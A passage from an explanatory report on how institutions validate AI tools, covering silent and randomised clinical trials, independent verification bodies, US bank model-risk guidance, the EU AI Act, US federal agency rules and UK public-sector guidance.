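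| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| All 41 judged potentially important | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |
| 32 chosen by clinicians using the data | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |

The team preferred the set of 32. The share of X-rays prioritised is the most reliable figure in the table, because it depends only on the software's output. A hospital could learn from it that the software would have moved about 3,000 of the 13,802 X-rays up the queue.

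The cancer figures are weaker because nobody established which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, which implies that 4.4% of prioritised X-rays would show cancer. That figure would be about 2% if the true share of patients with cancer were 0.5%, and about 9% if it were 2%. They also report that 99.95% of unprioritised X-rays would be free of detectable cancer, but at a prevalence of 1%, 99% of X-rays picked at random would be free of it.

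The original reports had mentioned an abnormality in every known cancer case, so the study cannot show whether the software would catch cancers that radiologists miss. The team also chose the 32 findings using the same X-rays on which it measured them, which it describes as calibration rather than independent validation. Some authors worked for two companies that supplied the technology.

### What hidden output cannot show

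A silent trial can predict which X-rays would move up the queue, but not whether patients would benefit. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested for this benefit at five other English trusts, with a different product. The software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue only on randomly chosen days, but radiologists could see its marks on the images every day.

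Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In UCLH's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Woznitza blames the steps after the report, such as CT appointments and clinic slots. The trial did not compare AI with no AI, so it does not show whether the marks themselves helped.

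It also shows roughly how long a silent trial has to follow patients. When both the software and the radiologist had judged an X-ray normal, patients who turned out to have lung cancer waited a median of 177 days for the diagnosis. An evaluator who stopped after two months would have counted most of these misses as correct readings.

Staff may also ignore the output once they can see it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for possible errors. For serious problems, it shows a red alert that clinicians must acknowledge but need not act on. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, so it could count the alerts they would have seen.

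In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than clinicians who did not see them. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good, so accuracy was not the main obstacle. Penda then added coaching, feedback and advice from colleagues, and the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

Independent doctors rated a sample of records from the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

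Fewer recorded errors did not clearly make patients healthier. A later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, not a significant difference. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians nonetheless made better decisions. Because treatment failures were so rare, the margin of error on the difference is at least half a percentage point either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

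### Silent trial, pilot or randomised trial?

| | Silent trial | Limited pilot | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output? | Nobody | A small group under close supervision | Randomly chosen staff, sites or days |
| What can it show? | Accuracy, missing data, delays and number of alerts | How staff use the tool and what gets in their way | Whether the tool changes decisions or outcomes |
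| Main weakness | No evidence about behaviour or benefit | Too small for rare harms, and often no fair comparison | Cost and time |

Penda's first month with the tool worked much like a beta test, in which real users try a nearly finished product while the developers keep improving it. Observers who sat with clinicians found that the tool had become slow because many clinics were calling the model at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A silent trial at full volume might have caught the delay, but it would have been less likely to reveal that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the tool's advice came too late.

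Before that, Penda had audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. Its quality team could rate 99 and found no harmful advice. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the advice could still have been harmful, so the audit justified a supervised rollout better than an unsupervised one.

Randomised trials need far more cases. Woznitza and colleagues calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group to detect a ten-day improvement, which required about 100,000 X-rays. Few developers run such trials. HealthDay (2026) reports that an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States found only three that had been through an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

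An institution does not need all three methods for every tool. If a good randomised trial elsewhere has shown a benefit, a hospital can run a silent trial to check the tool on its own data and thresholds, then a short pilot to check how its own staff use it. If nobody has shown a benefit and the tool is expensive or risky, a randomised trial is worth running, and it can be simple to organise. A police force could switch its witness-statement tool on for randomly chosen shifts, then compare the time officers spend and the errors in signed statements between shifts with and without the tool.

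### Live data and withheld warnings

A silent trial still processes personal data, and institutions handle permission differently. The Greater Manchester trusts treated their trial as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethical approval, and did not involve patients in designing it. Woznitza and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and put up notices explaining how to opt out. Only one person opted out, which may mean patients didn't mind or that few read the notices.

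Penda relied on a general consent form covering research and follow-up calls, and patients had agreed to it in 78% of eligible visits. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

Withholding a correct warning is a harder problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent running complicates informed consent, because the system may hold information that could help a patient. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are right. The Toronto trial supports this defence, because its model classified every kidney as obstructed and so produced no useful warnings.

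But a doctor can check a single warning even when the model as a whole is unproven. If the software marks a collapsed lung on an X-ray that nobody has read, a quick look at the image would show whether it is right. A hospital could have a clinician outside the treating team review the most urgent alerts each day and call the ward about any they confirm. The evaluators would have to report these cases separately, because the call changes what happens to the patient.

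Reviewing every disagreement would take much more work. In the English randomised trial, the software and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and recommended action for 4,994, most often for minor findings a family doctor could handle. The trial's abstract gives 6,750, apparently because it also counts the disagreements nobody reviewed.

Privacy measures can hinder such a rescue. The Greater Manchester team anonymised its data before analysis, and acknowledges that some apparent false alarms may have been undiagnosed cancers. Analysts who find a suspicious case in anonymised data cannot contact the patient. If the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key from the analysts, a clinician can still trace the patient when a warning is right.

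## Who should carry out the check?

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers got very different results for the same sepsis model, probably in part because they defined sepsis differently. Every tester must also decide which cases to include and what counts as an error, so what the tester knows and wants can affect the result.

A deployer can leave the check to the provider, give it to the team introducing the system, give it to a separate unit, or bring in an outside body.

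| | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the model, but not the deployer's cases or staff | Full access to the model | Wants the sale | Low, since many customers share it |
| Deployer's project team | Knows the work, but may know little about testing | The deployer's records and staff | Wants the project to succeed | Staff time |
| Separate unit in the deployer | Knows the institution and can build up testing skills | The same, if managers support it | Has no stake in the project, but has the same employer | Permanent specialist staff |
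| Outside body | Knows testing, but has to learn the work | Whatever the other two allow | Depends on who chooses and pays it | A fee, plus staff time to help |

None of the four starts with all the information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes upstream information, which the developer holds, from downstream information about how the system works in use. For example, the supplier of a witness-statement tool may know why it invents details, while the police force can find out how often officers miss them. Kalkar and colleagues add that often nobody collects the downstream information.

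The provider's check is the cheapest, and EU law lets many providers carry out their own conformity assessments. But neither the provider nor the institution's project team is neutral. A manager who chose a tool and promised savings from it may want it to pass as much as the provider does.

Having a separate unit carry out the check reduces this problem without losing local knowledge. In the Toronto kidney trial, for example, the research team that ran the model was separate from the treating clinicians. US federal agencies must also get an independent review of their high-impact systems, but someone else in the same agency can do it.

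Hospitals can find plenty of advice on setting up such a body, but much less on running one. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. All 19 stressed the role of multidisciplinary bodies, and 18 included validation or evaluation. But 17 scored three or lower out of seven for implementability, which includes feasibility and the resources required.

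### Why the deployer needs grounds of its own

Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down a loan application. The applicant will complain to the bank, which chose the software, set its threshold and made the decision. If the bank can only reply that the supplier tested the software, it gives a reason to trust the supplier in general, but no reason to think the software works for similar applicants at the bank's threshold. The supplier may not have tested it on such applicants or at that threshold. The bank therefore needs evidence it understands and can explain to the applicant, a regulator or a court.

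Hospitals rely on a drug's clinical trials without repeating them because they have good reason to expect the drug to work much as it did in the trials. By contrast, the same sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

The bank can have its own grounds for relying on the system without running every test itself. It can use results from the supplier or a third party if it has read them, knows which version and cases they cover, and has checked anything that might differ at the bank.

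The law can give a deployer another reason to check. In September 2026, US regulators proposed guidance under which banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not final. Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments.

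A deployer that depends on its supplier for evidence may be unable to account for its system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm. The agency failed to provide complete and credible data on time when the state's auditor asked for it, and this hindered later audits.

### How banks separate builders from validators

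Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of such models. It is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

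SR 11-7 said that validators should generally be people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. Banks and their suppliers came to rely heavily on the guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An analyst who reports to the head of lending may have the expertise but lack the independence, while an outside consultant may have both but lack the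 standing.

Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. Banks therefore don't need a separate validation department, but they should deal with conflicts of interest between developers and validators. Internal auditors, if involved, generally check whether the validation process works instead of validating the models again.

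Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model earlier, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also expect banks to validate purchased models, using their own staff or outsiders, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank should learn how the supplier designed the model and what data went into it, compare the model's output with actual outcomes, and document and evaluate any customisation.

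The guidance has limited force, however. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They also expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers machine-learning models that predict whether a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced its default model with a language model that read applications and recommended decisions, the new system could fall outside the guidance even though it did much the same job. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems with AI themselves.

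The OCC said in the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. It then issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), in November. The title is the OCC's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order.

The OCC's supervisory framework (2026) bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may call for "more independent validation". But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks and that the degree of independence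 may vary with the use.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the regulators' umbrella group has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI.

Fifteen years of SR 11-7 are good evidence that large banks can separate builders from validators, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents failures. The agencies based their revision of the guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and gave no figures on how many bad models independent validators had stopped.

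### Independent verification organisations

Outside assessors could be more independent than a bank's own validators, but someone must decide when they are needed, give them access and pay them. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues published a proposal on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets specified requirements. Most American laws and bills on IVOs focus on frontier model developers and catastrophic risks, but Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to serve deployers too and to look at more ordinary harms.

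Lawmakers would decide which systems need an IVO. Their criteria would include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data are, how much the system does by itself, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether they can contest its decisions. Lawmakers would also consider whether a regulator can already assess the system independently. An employer might need an IVO for a model that screens job applicants, but not for the same model when staff use it to draft emails. For some uses, the developer's internal tests or compliance with existing sector rules would be enough.

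Each finding would apply only within an "evaluation boundary", which records details such as the version, permitted uses, users, data, human oversight and anything the IVO did not examine. Suppose an IVO tests a witness-statement tool on theft interviews in Hertfordshire. Another police force could not automatically adopt the finding, and Hertfordshire could not apply it to interviews about domestic abuse. If the supplier changed the language model, the IVO would have to reassess the tool.

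Before testing, the IVO would write a plan stating its question, methods and the evidence it needs, and record any later changes. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld something important, the IVO could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company could get a better result by hiding the records of its failures.

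The IVOs would need checking as well. A separate body would approve each one for particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors could not assess cyberattack capabilities. That body would also review high-stakes evaluations, those that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. Certification bodies would test individual evaluators' skills, where possible by slipping test cases into their ordinary work, much as a police force might plant errors in draft statements to test whoever reviews them.

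Many of the necessary bodies do not exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for IVO status, but it does not require anyone to use an IVO. People from organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation helped write the proposal, so they may have an interest in a larger market for it. This is a reason to look closely at who would pay, though not to reject their arguments.

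### The evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposes a simpler plan in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee them, and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new auditing firms.

The federation compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products as safe. Government bodies now test some frontier models, so the federation overstates its case when it argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. But companies do choose many of their outside assessors.

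A federal clearinghouse might be open to political pressure. The federation says recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and cites this as a reason for private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. But an administration that could influence the clearinghouse might also influence which auditors it accredited and which audits they received. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs could sit outside government to protect it from political shifts.

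### Can outside assessors be independent and useful?

#### Payment by the company under assessment

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies will shop around for lenient assessors in the same way.

Under their plan, the law would make companies pay into a common fund, and an administrator would assign and pay the IVOs. A company could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Assessors would receive the same pay whether the system passed or failed, with no bonus for finding more faults. They could not sell advice to the companies they evaluated, and anyone who owned shares in a company, or had a close relative who did, could not take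 part in its evaluation.

The clearinghouse also separates choosing an assessor from paying for one, but its fee is voluntary, so a provider that expected a bad result could stay out unless its customers insisted on a clearinghouse audit. The mandatory fund is better at preventing this, though it would be harder to get through a legislature.

Neither payment system can ensure that assessors think independently. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and many share social circles and views about AI risk with the staff of frontier companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which proposes another independently run fund, also warns that money is not enough without professional rules and other checks.

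The problem is smaller when a deployer hires the assessor. A police force that pays a university to test a supplier's tool would suffer if the university missed a serious fault, so it has some reason to want a strict test. That reason weakens once the chief constable has publicly announced the tool. The force can guard against this by publishing the acceptance criteria beforehand and agreeing to let the university publish its results.

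#### Lack of local knowledge

The IVO proposal addresses this objection better than the clearinghouse does. Its evaluation teams would include people who know the field and, where necessary, the local community, and they would interview the deployer's staff. The clearinghouse is meant mainly for auditing model developers, and a hospital would learn little from those audits about its own patients or alert thresholds.

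But if each finding applied to only one setting, 40 police forces using the same tool would need 40 full evaluations from a small profession. Kalkar and colleagues rule out only automatic transfer between settings, so an IVO could test the common parts once, and each force could then test accents, staff and record systems itself. Each force would still have to show that its version and configuration matched those in the original evaluation.

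#### Handing off responsibility

An institution that pays for an outside assessment may be tempted to accept a pass without judging the system for itself. Investors made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis when they relied on top ratings for securities that contained risky mortgages.

Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by treating IVO findings as "evidence, not verdicts", leaving regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do with them. But the law may encourage companies to use a finding as a defence. Connecticut's pilot programme, for example, lets companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The clearinghouse carries the same risk, because accreditation makes an auditor's approval look more official.

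The best protection is for the deployer to keep the go/no-go decision and require the person who signs it to explain why the outside assessor's findings apply. If that person cannot say which version the assessor tested or what the assessor left out, the institution is not ready to deploy the system.

When a large institution deploys a consequential system, a separate internal unit should probably lead the check. It can use the provider's results and hire outsiders for security tests or other specialised work, while the project team supplies cases and users. An outside body should lead when the possible harm is severe, when the institution lacks the expertise, or when its senior managers are too committed to the project for an internal unit to stop it.

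### What small institutions can share

A small hospital or police force may have no staff to spare for a separate unit. US regulators already expect less of small banks. The OCC's guidance does not require community banks, which are mostly small and local, to validate their models every year. But a wrongful rejection by a small bank harms an applicant as much as one by a large bank, so it makes sense to look for cheaper ways to check.

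The cheapest option is the "four-eyes principle" that Tech Policy Press recommends for assessors, which requires a second person to approve the work. A force with only three analysts could keep one out of the project to review the test at the end. If all three are involved, it could ask a neighbouring force to lend an analyst. But two forces that regularly review each other's tools might become reluctant to criticise each other, so a group of several forces would do better to rotate reviewers.

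Small institutions can also share test cases, but a public collection will soon lose much of its value if suppliers train or adjust their tools on it. A trusted body could keep the cases secret and run each tool on them. NIST has started a similar programme of standardised, independent evaluations of AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A shared laboratory could also pay for security specialists and recording equipment that few small forces would fund themselves.

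Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their common fund for reusable methods, training and better access to information, and make the resulting public-interest work available to everyone on equal terms. They would also publish combined findings about recurring failures. A small hospital could then check for faults already found elsewhere, even if it never hired an IVO.

Banks could also share checks on suppliers. Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the FDIC is in early talks with bank trade groups about a body to certify technology suppliers that pass voluntary checks. This could save hundreds of small banks from each asking a supplier the same questions. Each bank would still need to know how the tool performed on the bank's own customers.

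Shared results are less informative about each member than about the group as a whole. Suppose ten forces each test the tool on 30 witness statements and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the 300 clean statements put an upper limit of about 1% on the average error rate across the ten forces, but each force's own 30 statements only limit its rate to about 10%. If the tool never made a serious error at nine forces but made one in 5% of statements at the tenth, perhaps because of a strong local accent, the combined test would still find no errors about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%).

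The ten forces can reduce this risk by comparing their local accents, recording equipment, types of crime and configurations before they combine their results. A force that differs from the others should spend its limited testing time on that difference. If its witnesses have an unusual accent, for example, it could rely on the group's results for security and shutdown and use all its own test cases for interviews with local people.

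## What do laws and official rules require?

The law partly determines who has to check an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider to do most of the testing. In the US, the White House has instructed federal agencies to test the systems they use. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its public bodies rely mainly on guidance that makes them responsible for the checks.

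| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | UK public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The provider | The agency that uses the system | The body that uses the system |
| When? | Before sale or first use | Before deployment, except in pilots | Before use and after changes |
| Against what standard? | Metrics and thresholds that the provider sets beforehand | Expected real-world outcomes | Measures that the body chooses, sometimes with suggested values |
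| What if they don't comply? | Fines | The agency must stop using the system | Depends on other laws and on internal discipline |

### What providers must test under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Its central testing duty for AI systems covers only high-risk ones. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, still lets a provider conclude that a system on the list of uses poses no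 significant risk, but the provider has to document that conclusion before release.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* (paragraphs 6 to 8) requires providers to test a high-risk system to find the best ways of reducing its risks, and to make sure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the EU AI Act's other requirements. Providers can test at any stage of development but must test before the system goes on the market or into service. They must also define suitable metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance.

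This resembles the rule that acceptance criteria should be set before the results are known, but Article 9 doesn't specify a threshold or a number of test cases. Suppose a provider decides that its hiring tool must recognise at least 80% of suitable applicants, then tests it on 20 suitable applicants. A tool with a true rate of 70% would pass about 24% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if the test used 200. Both tests use a threshold set in advance. A regulator could object that 20 cases were too few, but would have to rely on the article's general wording, because it doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic.

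The provider may also never have met the deployer it is testing for. Article 9 requires providers to consider the "presumable context" of use and the training they can expect deployers to have. The provider of a sepsis model could presume a typical hospital in good faith, and the model could still need a very different threshold at the hospital that uses it.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

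Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and public benefits, the provider does this alone, under a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (Article 43, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*). A notified body is an outside organisation officially approved to carry out these assessments.

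Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes a procedure in which the provider checks its own quality management system, its technical documentation against the requirements, and its design and development process. The procedure does not require a review by anyone who did not build the system.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception among the listed uses. According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, their providers can choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body only if they have applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

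Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. For regulated products, the provider follows the product's existing procedure. That procedure may let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

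### What deployers must do

Articles 26 and 27 cover deployers. In Yorke's summary, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, make sure the people who oversee the system have the competence, training, authority and support they need, and suspend use under certain risk conditions. Public bodies must also assess the effects of some uses on fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessment for this, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to help.

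Neither article requires deployers to test the system on their own cases. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. But a city could follow the instructions, train its staff, complete its rights assessment and still not know how often the system is wrong about its residents.

The Digital Omnibus now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The new article does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

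### When a public body becomes a provider

Under the Act, a public authority is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Yorke points out that a public body that builds a classifier on a model it has bought may therefore be the provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

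For example, a city might buy a chatbot to draft letters, then start using it to rank applications for housing benefit. The city would then have to carry out the Article 9 tests itself. The chatbot's original provider would have to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the city access for testing. Since the Digital Omnibus, a provider that refuses can be fined.

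But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier of a general chatbot can easily put that in its terms, so the city should read them before it repurposes the chatbot. It could end up with all of a provider's duties without any of the original provider's evidence.

### When the EU duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The Digital Omnibus postponed them only days before:

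| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems for the listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 43 itself is outside the postponed part of the Act, but it has little effect until the requirements it assesses come into force.

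The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption for existing systems also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as one was lawfully sold before the deadline and the design stays the same. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new private employers in 2032 without meeting Article 9. An employer that buys such a tool should ask when it first went on the market, because it can be sold in the EU without having been tested to the Act's standard. The exemption may also discourage providers from improving older systems, since a significant redesign would end it.

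Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others are still in development, so providers have little official help in deciding, for instance, which error rates to measure.

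Once the duties apply, most breaches will carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities, so a company and a ministry could face very different penalties for the same omission.

### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). In it, OMB mostly urged agencies to adopt AI faster, but also set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whether an agency buys or builds it. The practices do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt.

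An AI use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and public services. This applies even if a human is involved in the process. The memorandum lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

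The phrase "principal basis" leaves room for argument. An agency could say that a risk score is only one of several things a caseworker reads, even if caseworkers nearly always follow it. A tool for drafting witness statements isn't on the list, so a federal police agency would have to decide whether the tool's drafts were a principal basis for later decisions, such as whether to charge someone.

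#### Testing and the impact assessment

The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. They must also identify the benefits they expect and plan how to reduce the risks. This comes closer to local validation than Article 9 does, because the agency that will use the system does the testing. But the memorandum sets no metric or pass mark, and does not explicitly require agencies to use their own test cases.

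An agency that cannot see the model, its code or its data still has to test. Vought suggests sending queries to the system and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Sending queries is safer because the agency sees every output and can keep the answer key to itself. If the supplier runs the test, it sees the cases and could adjust the system to suit them. The memorandum's purchasing advice, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), encourages agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on known test data. An agency that has to rely on the supplier to run the test could use new cases each time and withhold the correct answers.

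Before deployment, the agency must also complete an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the timetable for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on development reviews it for concerns or gaps. The person who accepts the risk then receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

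This independent review is weaker than the kind banks use. US bank regulators expect a model's critics to have enough influence to get changes made, while M-25-21 requires only that the reviewer took no part in development. The reviewer could report to the manager who wants the system, cannot block it, and does not have to repeat any tests. The signature still has some value because it ties a named person to a decision made with the objections on file.

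#### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

The memorandum exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. The memorandum does not define "limited", so a pilot could affect many people before anyone had properly tested the system. British police guidance is stricter, since the College of Policing wants forces to ensure that a tool's output does not affect the public during a trial. An agency that mainly wants to know how accurate a system is could find out from a silent trial, without using the exemption.

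The Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system by finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary. As AGORA's copy shows, the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so publication is an important safeguard because it lets outsiders judge the reasons.

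Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. In principle, this is a stronger remedy than a fine, which a provider can pay while its system stays in use. But the agency and OMB have to enforce it themselves, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A person who loses a benefit because of an untested system would need another law to challenge the decision.

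### How the UK relies on guidance

Yorke compared UK and EU rules by analysing 19 documents from UK public bodies and 18 from EU ones, all current in late October 2026. The UK documents put more emphasis on public bodies checking their own use of AI. The government's AI Playbook, for example, calls for them to find objective measures for a system's outputs but sets no common metric or threshold. A guide from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times.

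British guidance can be more specific than either the AI Act or M-25-21, as in the College of Policing's own-data rule and the Central Digital and Data Office's default values. These documents are written for the organisation that has the cases and the staff, so they deal directly with the differences between sites that providers' tests miss.

The consequences of ignoring the guidance are less certain. Yorke found examples such as disciplinary action within the Department for Work and Pensions and possible legal action under equality law. These follow from breaches of particular duties, not automatically from an incorrect AI output. A council that skipped its tests might face no penalty unless the system discriminated against someone or broke another law.

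Outsiders may also struggle to notice that a council skipped them. The UK's template for public records about algorithms lets a body leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. The record names the role accountable for the tool rather than a person.

### What the rules leave to organisations

Both the UK and the EU documents expect organisations to test before use, monitor the system, test again after changes and have people review outputs when the stakes are high. Yorke then compared the documents with the results of the experiment on parliamentary questions, to see whether they dealt with the problems it had exposed:

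| Issue | What the documents ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Suitable measures and thresholds | Which measures, and how strict |
| Different answers to the same input | Consistent performance in the EU, repeated prompts in the UK | How much disagreement is acceptable |
| Disputed test cases | Nothing specific | Whether to leave them out, and whether to say so |
| Human review | Competent reviewers who can intervene | How to choose the outputs they see |
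| Overall conclusions | An assessment of risks and intended purpose | Whether the conclusions would survive a change of configuration |

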